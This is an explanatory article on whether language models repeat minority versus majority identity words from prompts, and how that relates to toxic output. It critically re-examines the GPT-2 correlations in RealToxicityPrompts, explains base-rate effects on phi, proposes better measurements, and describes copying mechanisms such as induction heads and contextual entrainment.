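# How minority and majority identity words in prompts reappear in text generated by language models, and how this relates to toxic output

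## Identity words, prompts and toxic text: the background

A language model is more likely to name a social group in its output when the prompt names that group. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the link was somewhat stronger for "woman", "gay" and "black" than for "man", "straight" and "white". Their paper is about toxic text, roughly text that is rude or abusive, and reports this finding in a few lines of its appendix. They looked at identity words because words for minorities often appear in abusive writing. A model that readily repeats these words might also repeat the abuse, though that is a guess.

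### From prompt to continuation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, give the example "This is preposterous!", which a model might take in as six tokens: "This", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!". The prompt is the text that someone feeds in. From it the model computes, for every token in a vocabulary of some 30,000 to 250,000, the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. What accumulates after the prompt is the continuation, and its probability is a product with one factor for each token:

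P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the prompt and on the tokens the model has produced so far. The word "gay" in a prompt can therefore affect every later token. If the model also produces "gay" at the fifth step, its input contains the word twice from the sixth step on.

The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most probable one each time, which always gives the same continuation for the same prompt. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so a token with probability 0.2 is drawn about one time in five. Many studies first exclude the least probable tokens. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability (90 per cent in their case) and draws among those. They drew 25 continuations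 for each prompt, each at most 20 tokens long, or about a sentence. Because sampling is random, a single continuation is weak evidence, and a claim that a model repeats a word is about how often it does so over many draws.

GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of text from English web pages. A chat model starts as a base model and then gets further training on good answers written by people, and often also on a reward that approximates people's preferences between answers. Given the prompt "I'm gay and I can't sleep", a base model may continue in the same voice, as if finishing a forum post, while a chat model replies to the person. A repeated "gay" therefore means something different in each case, because the base model is continuing an invented narrator's account and the chat model is mentioning something about its user.

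### Identity mentions, minority terms and majority terms

An identity mention is a word or phrase that names a social group. "Straight" is an identity mention in "a straight man" but not in "a straight road", although a program that only matches spellings will count both. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) separates plain descriptive mentions such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim" from slurs and from reclaimed words such as "queer", which give less offence when members of the group use them. The GPT-2 finding covers only plain descriptive mentions.

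Gehman and colleagues took their six words from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* by Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) and sorted them into a minority list and a majority list. "Woman" is on the minority list, although women are about half of the population. This follows a usage from American sociology whose history Iwama (2024) traces in *Concept of a Minority, Affirmative Action, and Social Movements*. Until the 19th century, "minority" in American English meant either being under age or being the smaller number. In 1945 the sociologist Louis Wirth redefined a minority, without reference to numbers, as people who, because of physical or cultural traits, are "singled out from the others in the society in which they live" for unequal treatment.

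Wirth's 1941 examples of minorities did not include women. Helen Hacker was the first to apply the term to them, in a 1951 article, as McLaughlin notes in *Heather McLaughlin's Reflections on "Women as a Minority Group"*. According to a 1969 American dictionary of sociology, a minority group need be neither a minority nor a group, and people would rarely use the term for a small, privileged group. The British sociologist Michael Banton doubted that it made sense to call Black South Africans under apartheid a minority when they were most of the country's population. Iwama points out that the United Nations still defines minorities by small numbers together with nationality, ethnicity, religion or language.

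Research on language models has mostly kept the American sense of "minority". *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, uses the word for groups that often face oppression, discrimination or prejudice from a US perspective, and it includes women. A minority term is a word for a group with less social power or smaller numbers in the society under study, and a majority term is a word for a group with more. This is probably the right distinction for studying abuse, which follows social standing more closely than group size. However, it puts words with little else in common under one label. "Woman" is an everyday noun, "gay" is much rarer, and "black" is also a colour, so an average over the three can hide large differences between them.

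### Toxicity and hate speech

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), human raters used it to label about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, marking a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make the reader leave the discussion. Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, a free classifier that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues counted a continuation as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the tool and calls it the de facto standard. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop after December 31, 2026.

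Hartmann and colleagues criticize the definition for tying toxicity to people leaving. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxic posts evidently keep some people reading. The raters who labelled comments for the classifier also used a looser rule than the published one. They could label a comment toxic either because it was rude or because they expected it to make readers leave. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection that was half toxic, and no real body of text is.

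Hate speech overlaps with toxicity but is not the same thing. The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, defines it as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity, and adds that international human rights law has no universal definition. Calling another commenter an idiot is toxic but is not hate speech. A calm paragraph arguing that Muslims are unfit for public office is hate speech, but it may get a low toxicity score because nothing in it is rude. Classifiers also tend to err in the opposite direction, giving harmless sentences higher scores when they contain minority terms, although *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found this effect small for some groups. A toxicity score alone is therefore not enough to support a conclusion about hate speech, though Hartmann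 and colleagues complain that many studies use it that way.

### Three questions about one pair of prompts

Counterfactual prompts, such as "The gay man said" and "The straight man said", are identical except for the identity mention, so any consistent difference between their continuations must come from that word.

Measuring how much an identity word in a prompt carries over into the generated text requires a baseline, because "gay" will sometimes appear after a prompt that does not contain it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "gay" appears in 1 per cent of continuations of "The man said" and in 11 per cent of continuations of "The gay man said". The carry-over is the difference, 10 percentage points.

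A carry-over asymmetry occurs when identity words come back more for one group than for the other. If "straight" goes from 1 per cent to 6 per cent under the same treatment, its carry-over is 5 points, and the asymmetry is the gap between 10 points and 5. Comparing the 11 per cent with the 6 per cent directly would be less reliable, because one of the words might be more common in general.

To test whether the continuation is more hostile, the researcher uses a classifier or human readers to judge what the text expresses, regardless of whether the identity word reappears.

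Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model could continue the first prompt with "that being gay had never been a problem at work", which repeats the identity word but is friendly. A model can also portray one group worse than another without repeating either identity word, as GPT-2 did in an example from Sheng and colleagues. It continued "The straight person was known for" with "his ability to find his own voice and to speak clearly", and "The gay person was known for" with "his love of dancing, but he also did drugs". These examples were picked, so they show only that this can happen. Sheng and colleagues wanted to measure how a text portrays a group, which they call regard. They needed a new measure because existing tools missed obvious cases. Two popular programs for detecting positive and negative language rated a sentence about somebody who "worked as a pimp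 for 15 years" as neutral.

### Why repetition looked dangerous

Repetition of minority terms is a worry because, in ordinary writing, these terms often occur in toxic text. In the Wikipedia comments studied by Dixon and colleagues, "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic (9.6 per cent in the test set), so roughly 58 per cent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A model trained on such text will learn the association.

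Some minority words are linked to toxic text far more strongly than others. In the same data, "black" appeared in 0.7 per cent of toxic comments and 0.6 per cent of all comments, and "white" in 0.9 and 0.7 per cent. By the same calculation, comments with either word were toxic about 11 or 12 per cent of the time. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than overall. In a newer collection, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 75 per cent of the examples about Black people are toxic, compared with 33 per cent of those about Native Americans. These percentages don't measure natural rates, because nearly half of the whole collection is toxic, against about 4 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training text by Gehman and colleagues' count. Even the gap between groups may partly reflect how the examples were collected.

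Gehman and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, based on the tendency of models to copy their input. The model repeats a word such as "gay" from the prompt, and abusive tokens then become more probable because the word often appeared next to abuse in the training text. However, the word is already in the prompt, so it could have this effect without being repeated. A second occurrence might strengthen the effect, or it might only be a sign that the text has stayed on its subject. Correlating repeated words with each other cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the hostility of the continuations has to be measured directly.

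### Hostile text and kind text that reduces a person to a group

A returning identity word can also do harm without hostility, as when a model responds warmly but treats a person's group as the explanation of everything about them. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in six chat models. They took social media posts by people in distress, left out any that mentioned an identity, and put a sentence such as "I'm White." or "I'm an immigrant." in front of each. One writer, recovering from surgery, was worried about the rent and a relationship. When the post began with "I'm White.", one model mentioned "financial worries" in its reply, but when it began with "I'm an immigrant.", the same model wrote "your immigration status" instead, though the original post didn't mention immigration.

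Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering, a term from research on how medical students wrote about refugee patients. It was uncommon and occurred mostly with marginalized identities. Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to the identity in 4.6 per cent of replies in one set of posts and 8.7 per cent in another when the identity was marginalized, but in at most 0.5 per cent when it was a majority one. Another model, Phi-4-mini, almost never did it. Toxicity scores would probably miss such replies, since they are polite and sympathetic.

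It is harder to tell whether a reply of this kind does harm than whether an insult does. Goel and colleagues checked the replies against what the writer had said, but could not check whether they fit the writer's life. Discrimination does cause distress, and some immigrants who worry about the rent also worry about their immigration status. The guess might relieve them, while others would find that the model had replaced their account of their trouble with a story about their group.

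## The GPT-2 measurement and what its numbers show

The evidence that GPT-2 repeats minority words more than majority words consists of two correlation coefficients, 0.13 for minority words and 0.08 for majority words, which Gehman and colleagues report in an appendix. The coefficients are probably calculated correctly, but a correlation between whether a word appears in the prompt and whether it appears in the output depends on how common the word is, as well as on how much the prompt increases its chance of appearing. The six words probably differ a good deal in how common they are, and some of them usually mean something other than a group of people.

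### Half-sentences from the web

The prompts are the first halves of real sentences. Gehman and colleagues took the sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, which holds about 8 million English documents linked from Reddit posts with a popularity score of at least 3. They split the documents into sentences, removed any shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest with Perspective API. Then they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 score range, for a total of 100,000. They split each sentence at its middle word and kept the second half as the human continuation. After further cleaning, 99,016 prompts remained, averaging 11.7 tokens.

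Drawing equally from the four quarters provided enough toxic sentences to study. Only 2.1 per cent of the documents in the corpus score 0.5 or higher, compared with half of the selected sentences. After the split, 21,744 of the prompts (22 per cent) are toxic by themselves. This sampling is sensible for a study of toxicity, but it makes words that often occur in abusive sentences more common among the prompts than on the web, and the sentences around them more hostile than usual. The figure for "gay" therefore describes how GPT-2 continues a rather hostile sample of sentences about gay people. The model may repeat the word more or less often after an ordinary news sentence.

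The experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, as the budget did not allow a larger one. This version has 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). It generated 25 continuations for each prompt, or about 2.5 million short texts in total.

The six words came from a different kind of experiment, in which Sheng and colleagues compared how GPT-2 portrays women and men, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. They used only two groups for each trait to limit the work. They wrote ten sentence openings, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for", and replaced "XYZ" with each of six phrases to make 60 prompts. The phrases were "The woman", "The man", "The Black person", "The White person", "The gay person" and "The straight person". Gehman and colleagues kept only the bare words, such as "black" and "straight", and searched for them in existing web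 sentences. "Straight" before "person" nearly always refers to sexuality, but in a random web sentence it usually doesn't.

### The correlations

The appendix reports six correlations. Three are between the prompts and the text GPT-2 generated from them, and three are between the words in a prompt and its toxicity score.

| Words in the prompt | Correlation with the same kind of word in GPT-2's continuation | Correlation with the prompt's own toxicity |
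|---|---|---|
| Minority words | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Majority words | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Profanity | 0.169 | 0.43 |

Gehman and colleagues report the identity figures in a confusing sentence. They write that "identity mentions affect GPT-2's generations equally", and then that minority mentions are more likely than majority mentions to reappear in the generated text. They probably used "equally" to mean "likewise", since the previous sentence is about profanity. If it meant that the effects were equal in size, it would contradict the numbers that follow.

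All three correlations with the continuations are low. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. That share is 1.7 per cent for minority words, 0.6 per cent for majority words and 2.9 per cent for profanity. In the main part of the paper, Gehman and colleagues report a correlation of −0.08 between the toxicity of the two halves of the human sentences and describe the halves as "slightly anti-correlated". The correlation for majority words is the same size, but positive.

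The prompt can still matter a lot despite this result. When an event is rare, even a strong influence on it leaves most of the variation unexplained, because the event usually doesn't happen either way. A word can become eleven times as likely and still give a correlation of 0.13, as an example below shows.

Gehman and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the two identity correlations but don't state what they tested. They most likely tested each correlation against zero, a test that any correlation above about 0.01 would pass with 99,016 prompts. They report no test of the difference between 0.13 and 0.08. The standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.003 for this many prompts, so a gap of 0.05 is more than ten times the standard error of the difference. Rare words make the true error larger, perhaps by two or three times, but the gap would very probably appear again in another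 100,000 sentences searched for the same six words.

The number of prompts doesn't establish whether the gap would hold with different words. If minority status made no difference and a coin toss decided which word in each of the three pairs had the higher carry-over, the minority word would still come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight. The appendix doesn't give figures for the separate pairs, so the gap might come from only one of them.

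Gehman and colleagues omit other details needed to interpret the numbers. They don't report how often each word occurs in the prompts and in the continuations, whether they recorded the presence of an identity word or counted its occurrences, or how they combined the 25 continuations of a prompt. If they treated each list as a unit, a prompt with "gay" followed by a continuation with "woman" counts as a match, even though the continuation doesn't repeat "gay". The matching rule is also unknown. A search for the letters "man" will find "woman" and "many", while a search for the whole words "man" and "woman" will miss "men" and "women". The study ran five models, including GPT-3, but the carry-over figures are for GPT-2 only.

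The right-hand column of the table describes human-written text. Minority words are a little more common in toxic prompts than in others, but they account for only 1 per cent of the variation in the toxicity score, against 18 per cent for profanity. Part of this small correlation may arise because the classifier tends to overrate the toxicity of sentences with minority words. The appendix does not report the correlation between identity words in the prompt and toxicity in the continuation, which would bear most directly on the worry about abuse. Gehman and colleagues base their suggestion that toxicity spreads through repeated identity words on the two columns taken together.

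### Words with several meanings

"Black" and "white" are also colours, and "straight" is mostly an adverb or a description of a line. "Man" has at least three other uses: as an exclamation ("oh man"), as an old-fashioned word for humanity, and in fixed phrases such as "man-made". "Woman" and "gay" are much less ambiguous. So three words on the majority list have common other uses, compared with one on the minority list.

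People who count identity words in training text mostly avoid the ambiguous ones. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its models of that name, leaves "straight", "white" and "black" out of its table of the most frequent identity terms because they have many other uses. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a collection of business text, excludes the same three words, along with "bi", "pan", "ace" and "poly", because most of the examples checked were not about people's identities. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte training collection, counts phrases such as "black man" and "white woman" instead of the bare words.

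*ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of tests for bias in language models, reports how often words for race and ethnicity occur in OpenWebText2, a later collection of pages linked from Reddit. The word "white" occurs in 9.32 per cent of documents and "black" in 6.62 per cent, followed by "european" in 4.14 per cent, while "asian" occurs in 1.20 per cent. The researchers suppose that "white" and "black" often refer to the colours themselves, but they didn't check how often.

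The other meanings could pull the comparison in either direction. "Straight" probably lowers the majority figure. Suppose one in twenty uses of "straight" in the prompts is about sexuality, with a carry-over of 10 percentage points, and the rest are like "she went straight home", with a carry-over of 1 point. The measured carry-over would be about 1.5 points, most of it from uses unrelated to sexuality. Colour meanings may instead raise the carry-over of both "black" and "white", because a sentence about a black dress may well go on to mention its colour again or contrast it with something white. The published figures are not enough to work out the net effect. But the minority list seems likely to measure identity mentions better than the majority list, and that alone could produce a gap between them.

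Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, found that problems of this kind are common. They collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias, 7 of which had taken lists from earlier research. A reused list has been through many studies, but they warn that its words may differ in frequency and meaning in the new text. In one test, they used six published lists of female words to measure how closely collections of book reviews associated women with unpleasantness. The results were similar across lists for reviews of romance novels but varied widely for reviews of history and biography, although all six lists were meant to represent the same concept.

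### Measuring how much a word comes back

Even with perfect word lists there are several ways to put a number on carry-over, and they can disagree about which word comes back more. Four quantities are enough to define most of them:

- p is the share of prompts that contain the word.
- q is the share of continuations that contain it.
- a is the rate at which it occurs in continuations of prompts that contain it.
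- b is the rate at which it occurs in continuations of prompts that don't.

The simplest measure is the conditional rate a, which is how often a word used in a prompt reappears in the output. *ToxiGen* reports figures of this type. Human annotators found that 81 per cent of the sentences GPT-3 wrote with ordinary sampling mentioned the minority group that the prompt was about. But a conditional rate leaves out the baseline.

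The carry-over, a − b, is the measure to use for counting extra mentions. If it is 10 points, about ten more continuations in every hundred contain a mention when the prompt has the word than when it doesn't.

The ratio, a/b, shows how many times more likely than usual a word becomes after the prompt, so it is better suited to questions about how the model works. But it has a ceiling for common words, because a word with a base rate of 20 per cent can become at most five times as frequent. It is also unstable for very rare words. If b is 2 in 10,000, a few chance occurrences more or less will double or halve the ratio.

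The odds ratio avoids the ceiling. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds ratio is a/(1 − a) divided by b/(1 − b). For rare words it is close to the ordinary ratio. People easily misread it, because when both rates are high, an odds ratio of 12 means much less than "twelve times as often". *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) uses odds ratios to find the words that models associate most strongly with each group. The researchers also noticed that words such as "man", "woman" and "lesbian" occur often in the text about the corresponding group, the same pattern that interested Gehman and colleagues.

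All of these measures rely on counting words in sampled text. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can skip the sampling. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, define the change in log-probability of a token w when a context c comes before a query q:

Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the next token. In their example, the query is "Which country is Tokyo in?" and the context is "Paris is part of France." The change is positive for "France" if this context makes the model more likely to give that answer. For whole sentences, they average the log-probabilities over the tokens.

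The change in log-probability is the logarithm of a ratio, so it can register an effect on a word that would never turn up in 25 samples, but it can also make a trivial effect look large. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, which no user would notice, is as big on this scale as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent. The measure also applies to only one position in the text, whereas an identity word can return at any of the 20 tokens of a continuation.

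A larger problem affects any comparison between prompts that happen to contain a word and prompts that don't. Sentences with "gay" in them are about different subjects from sentences without it. Suppose a prompt runs "The court ruled that gay couples could", and suppose that "gay" then appears in 11 per cent of its continuations, compared with 1 per cent for prompts in general. If one deletes the word, the rest of the sentence still suggests a ruling about marriage, and "gay" might appear in 4 per cent of the continuations. Of the ten-point rise, the word itself would then account for seven points and the subject for three. (These figures are invented.)

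Counterfactual prompts isolate the counterfactual difference, which is the seven points. Distinguishing it from a − b matters for the asymmetry because some words are more closely tied to a subject than others. "Gay" narrows down what a sentence is about far more than "man" does. Two words with the same a − b in web text could therefore have different counterfactual differences, and the majority word could quite possibly have the larger one.

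### The same rise, two different correlations

The appendix reports a correlation instead of any of these measures. If Gehman and colleagues recorded only whether a word was present, that correlation is phi, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Its formula follows from the four quantities above in a few steps.

The share of cases in which the word is in both the prompt and the continuation is pa. If prompts had no influence, that share would be pq. The covariance is the gap between them, pa − pq. A continuation with the word follows either a prompt that has it or a prompt that lacks it, so q = pa + (1 − p)b. Putting this into the covariance gives p(1 − p)(a − b). To get the correlation, one divides by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)):

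phi = (a − b) × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

Phi is thus the carry-over multiplied by a factor that depends on how common the word is in the prompts and in the continuations. If the word occurs in fewer than half of the texts in each set, the factor is above 1 when the word is more common in the prompts and below 1 when it is more common in the continuations.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A minority word occurs in 2 per cent of prompts, and it appears in 1 per cent of continuations when the prompt lacks it and 11 per cent when the prompt has it. This makes q 0.02 × 0.11 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.012, the factor 1.29, and phi about 0.13. A majority word occurs in 3 per cent of prompts, and it appears in 5 per cent of continuations when the prompt lacks it and 15 per cent when the prompt has it. Here q is 0.03 × 0.15 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.053, the factor is 0.76, and phi is about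 0.08.

| Measure | Minority word | Majority word |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with the word in the prompt (a) | 11% | 15% |
| Rate without it (b) | 1% | 5% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 11 | 3 |
| Odds ratio | 12.2 | 3.4 |
| Change in log-probability (natural log of the ratio) | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Phi | 0.13 | 0.08 |

These are the two correlations that Gehman and colleagues published, yet in both cases putting the word in the prompt raises its rate by ten percentage points. The carry-over is therefore equal when measured as a difference, but much larger for the minority word when measured as a ratio. The majority word still reappears more often, at 15 per cent.

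A larger rise could even have a lower correlation. If a majority word occurred in 1 per cent of prompts and its rate rose from 10 to 34 per cent, phi would again be about 0.08, so this 24-point rise would have a lower correlation than the 10-point rise.

The way the 25 continuations are combined has a similar effect, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose we record whether a word appears in at least one of the 25, treating them as independent draws at the rates in the table. The minority word then appears after 95 per cent of the prompts that contain it and 22 per cent of the others, which gives a phi of 0.24. For the majority word, the figures are 98 and 72 per cent, and phi is 0.10. The percentage-point differences are now also unequal, at about 72 for the minority word and 26 for the majority word, because the majority word was already likely to appear somewhere in 25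 continuations.

Psychologists have long known about this weakness of correlations. In *The influence of base rates on correlations*, Babchishin and Helmus (2015) measured its size using the records of 60,415 Canadian offenders. They correlated each of 109 yes-or-no items with an officer's overall rating of the offender's risk. Items with more lopsided answers tended to have lower correlations with the rating, and the correlation between an item's distance from a 50/50 split and the size of its coefficient was −0.81. In *When effect sizes disagree*, McGrath and Meyer point out that the choice between two standard measures can change a study's conclusion, because one is more sensitive to base rates than the other.

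Rare events are harder to predict, and a correlation reflects that, so Babchishin and Helmus don't regard phi's sensitivity to base rates as simply an error. Phi is a fair measure of how well one can predict, within this particular set of prompts, whether a word will appear in the continuation. For comparisons between variables with different base rates, they recommend alternatives, of which the AUC held up best in their data. Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen continuation of a prompt with the word scores higher than a randomly chosen continuation of a prompt without it, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no data it equals 0.5 + (a − b)/2, so it depends only on the difference between a and b. In the example it is 0.55 for both words, which means there is no gap between them on this measure.

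The example uses made-up rates, so it shows only that the published figures are compatible with equal carry-over. The true rates could show a real asymmetry on every measure. Still, the distortion probably favors the finding, since "man" and "white" are likely to be more common in GPT-2's continuations than "gay". The safest reading of 0.13 and 0.08 is that both minority and majority words appear more often after prompts that contain them. Whether the effect is stronger for minority words depends on base rates missing from the appendix, and on whether "stronger" refers to extra mentions or to a multiple of the usual rate.

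### What a better measurement would need

Most of these gaps would take little work to fill. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, distributes a release of the dataset with 99,442 prompts and their toxicity scores, and the smallest GPT-2 runs on an ordinary computer. If someone repeated the original experiment and published p, q, a and b for each of the six words, readers could compute the differences, ratios, odds ratios and phi.

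The identity words would also have to be counted only when they describe people. One could count only phrases like "black man" and "gay couple", as was done for *The Pile*, or have people label a sample of sentences and train a program to sort the rest. Counting phrases is more reliable but misses many uses, such as "gay" in "he told his parents he was gay". The same rule has to apply to the continuations, or a prompt about a black man would match a continuation about a black car.

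Longer word lists would make it easier to rule out luck. With five pairs of words, the chance that the minority word comes out ahead every time by luck falls to 1 in 32. The list in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) has about 600 descriptors on 13 axes such as religion, age and ability, though the researchers warn that it contains only US English terms that they and their collaborators could think of. *ROBBIE* inserted phrases from that list into sentence openings written by Sheng and colleagues, producing 214,460 prompts like "The Catholic grandmother worked as". The identity words in these prompts have a clear meaning, so much of the material for a replication already exists.

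Matching minority words with majority words will be difficult even with a long list. People rarely use "heterosexual" or "cisgender" in everyday writing, and there is hardly any common word for someone who isn't disabled. A majority term that matches "gay" in both frequency and tone may not exist. The best option is probably to report each word separately and check whether minority status still makes a difference among words with similar base rates.

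Counterfactual prompts are the most important improvement. They should include a version with no identity word, as a baseline, as well as the swapped version. In their work on chat models, Goel and colleagues left some posts unchanged as a baseline. They also added "I'm a student." or "I'm a teacher." to the start of other posts, which shows what happens when a writer discloses something that isn't a social identity.

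Swapping identity words in real sentences often changes more than which group is named. "Straight pride" is a political provocation, unlike "gay pride", and "the first white president" makes a reader think of a different country or a joke. Sentence templates avoid this, but they are short and artificial, and a model may have little to write about except the group named in the template. It would make sense to use both, with human readers removing web sentences that no longer work after the swap.

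Error estimates have to account for the similarity between continuations of the same prompt. The word "gay" may reappear in most of the 25 continuations of a sentence about a marriage ruling, but in none of those for a sentence that mentions a gay actor in passing. If the correlation between continuations of the same prompt is ρ, then m of them carry about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, another invented figure, 25 continuations are equivalent to just over four independent ones. Treating all 2.5 million continuations as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

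One solution is the bootstrap. *ROBBIE* uses it for rates of toxic and negative output, drawing from the responses at random with replacement 10,000 times to see how much the result varies. For carry-over, each draw should take a whole prompt with all its continuations and keep counterfactual pairs together. To make a claim about minority words in general, one should also draw the words at random, because the choice of words is probably the largest source of uncertainty.

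The dataset also allows a comparison that needs no new text from a model. Each prompt comes with the human-written second half of its sentence, so one can compare how often "gay" or "straight" reappears there with how often it reappears in GPT-2's continuations. The human halves average only 12 tokens, so the continuations would have to be cut to the same length. If "gay" reappeared as often in the human text as in GPT-2's, the model would be following a pattern in its training text, and only repetition beyond the human rate would need an explanation in the model itself.

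## Why models repeat words from the prompt

Language models repeat words from the prompt mainly because words recur in the text they learn from, and training rewards a model for predicting this repetition. They do this with nearly any word, even a random one unrelated to the rest of the prompt. None of the main experiments on this tendency set out to test identity words, so applying the results to "gay" or "white" is an inference, though probably a safe one because the tendency is so general.

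### What training rewards

A text that has mentioned a bakery once is likely to mention it again. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, measured this in the English Wikipedia, using over 5.7 billion tokens cut into stretches of 1,024. For each count n they computed

Pₙ = average over all words w of P(next token is w | w has already occurred n times in the stretch)

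and found that Pₙ rises with n. Part of the rise may come from the averaging. Only very common words such as "the" occur twenty times in 1,024 tokens, so the figures for high counts describe different words from the figures for low counts.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained small models to predict the last quarter of each stretch of text from the first three quarters. For one model, they hid every earlier token that reappeared in the last quarter. For another, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The model without the repeated tokens finished with a higher loss, meaning it generally gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. Earlier occurrences of a word therefore help with prediction, and a model that uses them achieves a lower loss in training.

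Models repeat words from the prompt much more than ordinary text would justify. When Yan and colleagues repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt, the probability that LLaMA-7B would put "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They also tested repeated sequences in which two tokens stayed the same and the rest were random. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. Yan and colleagues call this effect token co-occurrence reinforcement, and it was stronger in larger models.

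### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism involves attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A language model processes text in layers, each with several heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mix of their information to what the model has computed at the current position.

An induction head completes a pattern of the form A B … A with B. Take the text "Priya Nair runs the bakery. On Sundays Priya", and assume that each name is a single token:

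1. At "Nair", a head in an early layer brings in information from the token just before. The position of "Nair" now holds the information that "Priya" preceded it.
2. At the second "Priya", a head in a later layer gives a high weight to any position that holds the information "preceded by Priya". That position is "Nair".
3. The same head raises the score of "Nair" as the next token.

The process doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the meaningless string "Category 40 ids node struction". When its first four tokens come up again, the model predicts "struction". The paper notes that researchers first identified induction heads in two-layer toy models and later found them in Llama-3-8B.

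An experiment by Yan and colleagues fits this account. When they stopped each token in LLaMA-65B from receiving information from the token directly before it, which disables the first step, the reinforcement between neighbouring tokens became ten times weaker.

Induction can make a model repeat an identity word when the word just before it in the prompt appears again. If a prompt contains "a gay man", the next "a" will make "gay" more likely. Induction cannot explain why "gay" should also become more likely after words that were never next to it.

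### Contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues found an effect that needs no such cue. A model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its context, which they call contextual entrainment. They asked models to complete statements of fact, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the correct answer is "orange". Before the question they placed one of four contexts:

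- **Related:** "On the inside, bananas are white."
- **Irrelevant:** "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- **Random:** a single word, such as "Promotion"
- **Counterfactual:** "On the inside, bananas are green."

The experiment compared the probability that GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2) and four Llama models gave to a word from the context ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green") with its probability when the models saw only the question. Even words that made no sense as answers became much more likely when they appeared in the context.

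| Model | Word from an irrelevant sentence, without → with the context | Random word, without → with the context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.007% → 0.53% | 0.018% → 0.23% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.036% → 0.37% | 0.043% → 0.55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.025% → 0.34% | 0.036% → 0.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.008% → 0.25% | 0.034% → 0.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.001% → 0.07% | 0.004% → 0.36% |

These are increases of roughly 10 to 100 times, but from such a low level that the word remains unlikely at any single position. Words from related sentences rose from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent to 2 to 5 per cent, a smaller multiple but a larger gain in percentage points. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning affects the size of the boost, though a boost can occur without it.

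Small probabilities add up over a continuation. A word with a 0.5 per cent chance at each of 20 positions would appear in about 10 per cent of continuations, while a word with a 0.007 per cent chance would appear in 0.14 per cent. In real text the chance varies greatly from one position to the next, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

### Switching the heads off

Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible by attaching an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct answer and the word from the context while turning off as few heads as possible. They ran this search separately for 15 kinds of fact, and each search selected 30 to 110 heads, about 3 to 11 per cent of the total.

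For questions about capital cities, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th among possible next tokens without the context and about 38th with it. When 36 attention heads were turned off and the context was kept, the word fell back to about 1,290th. With those heads off, the model's arithmetic, spelling correction and translation got worse by at most 3 percentage points.

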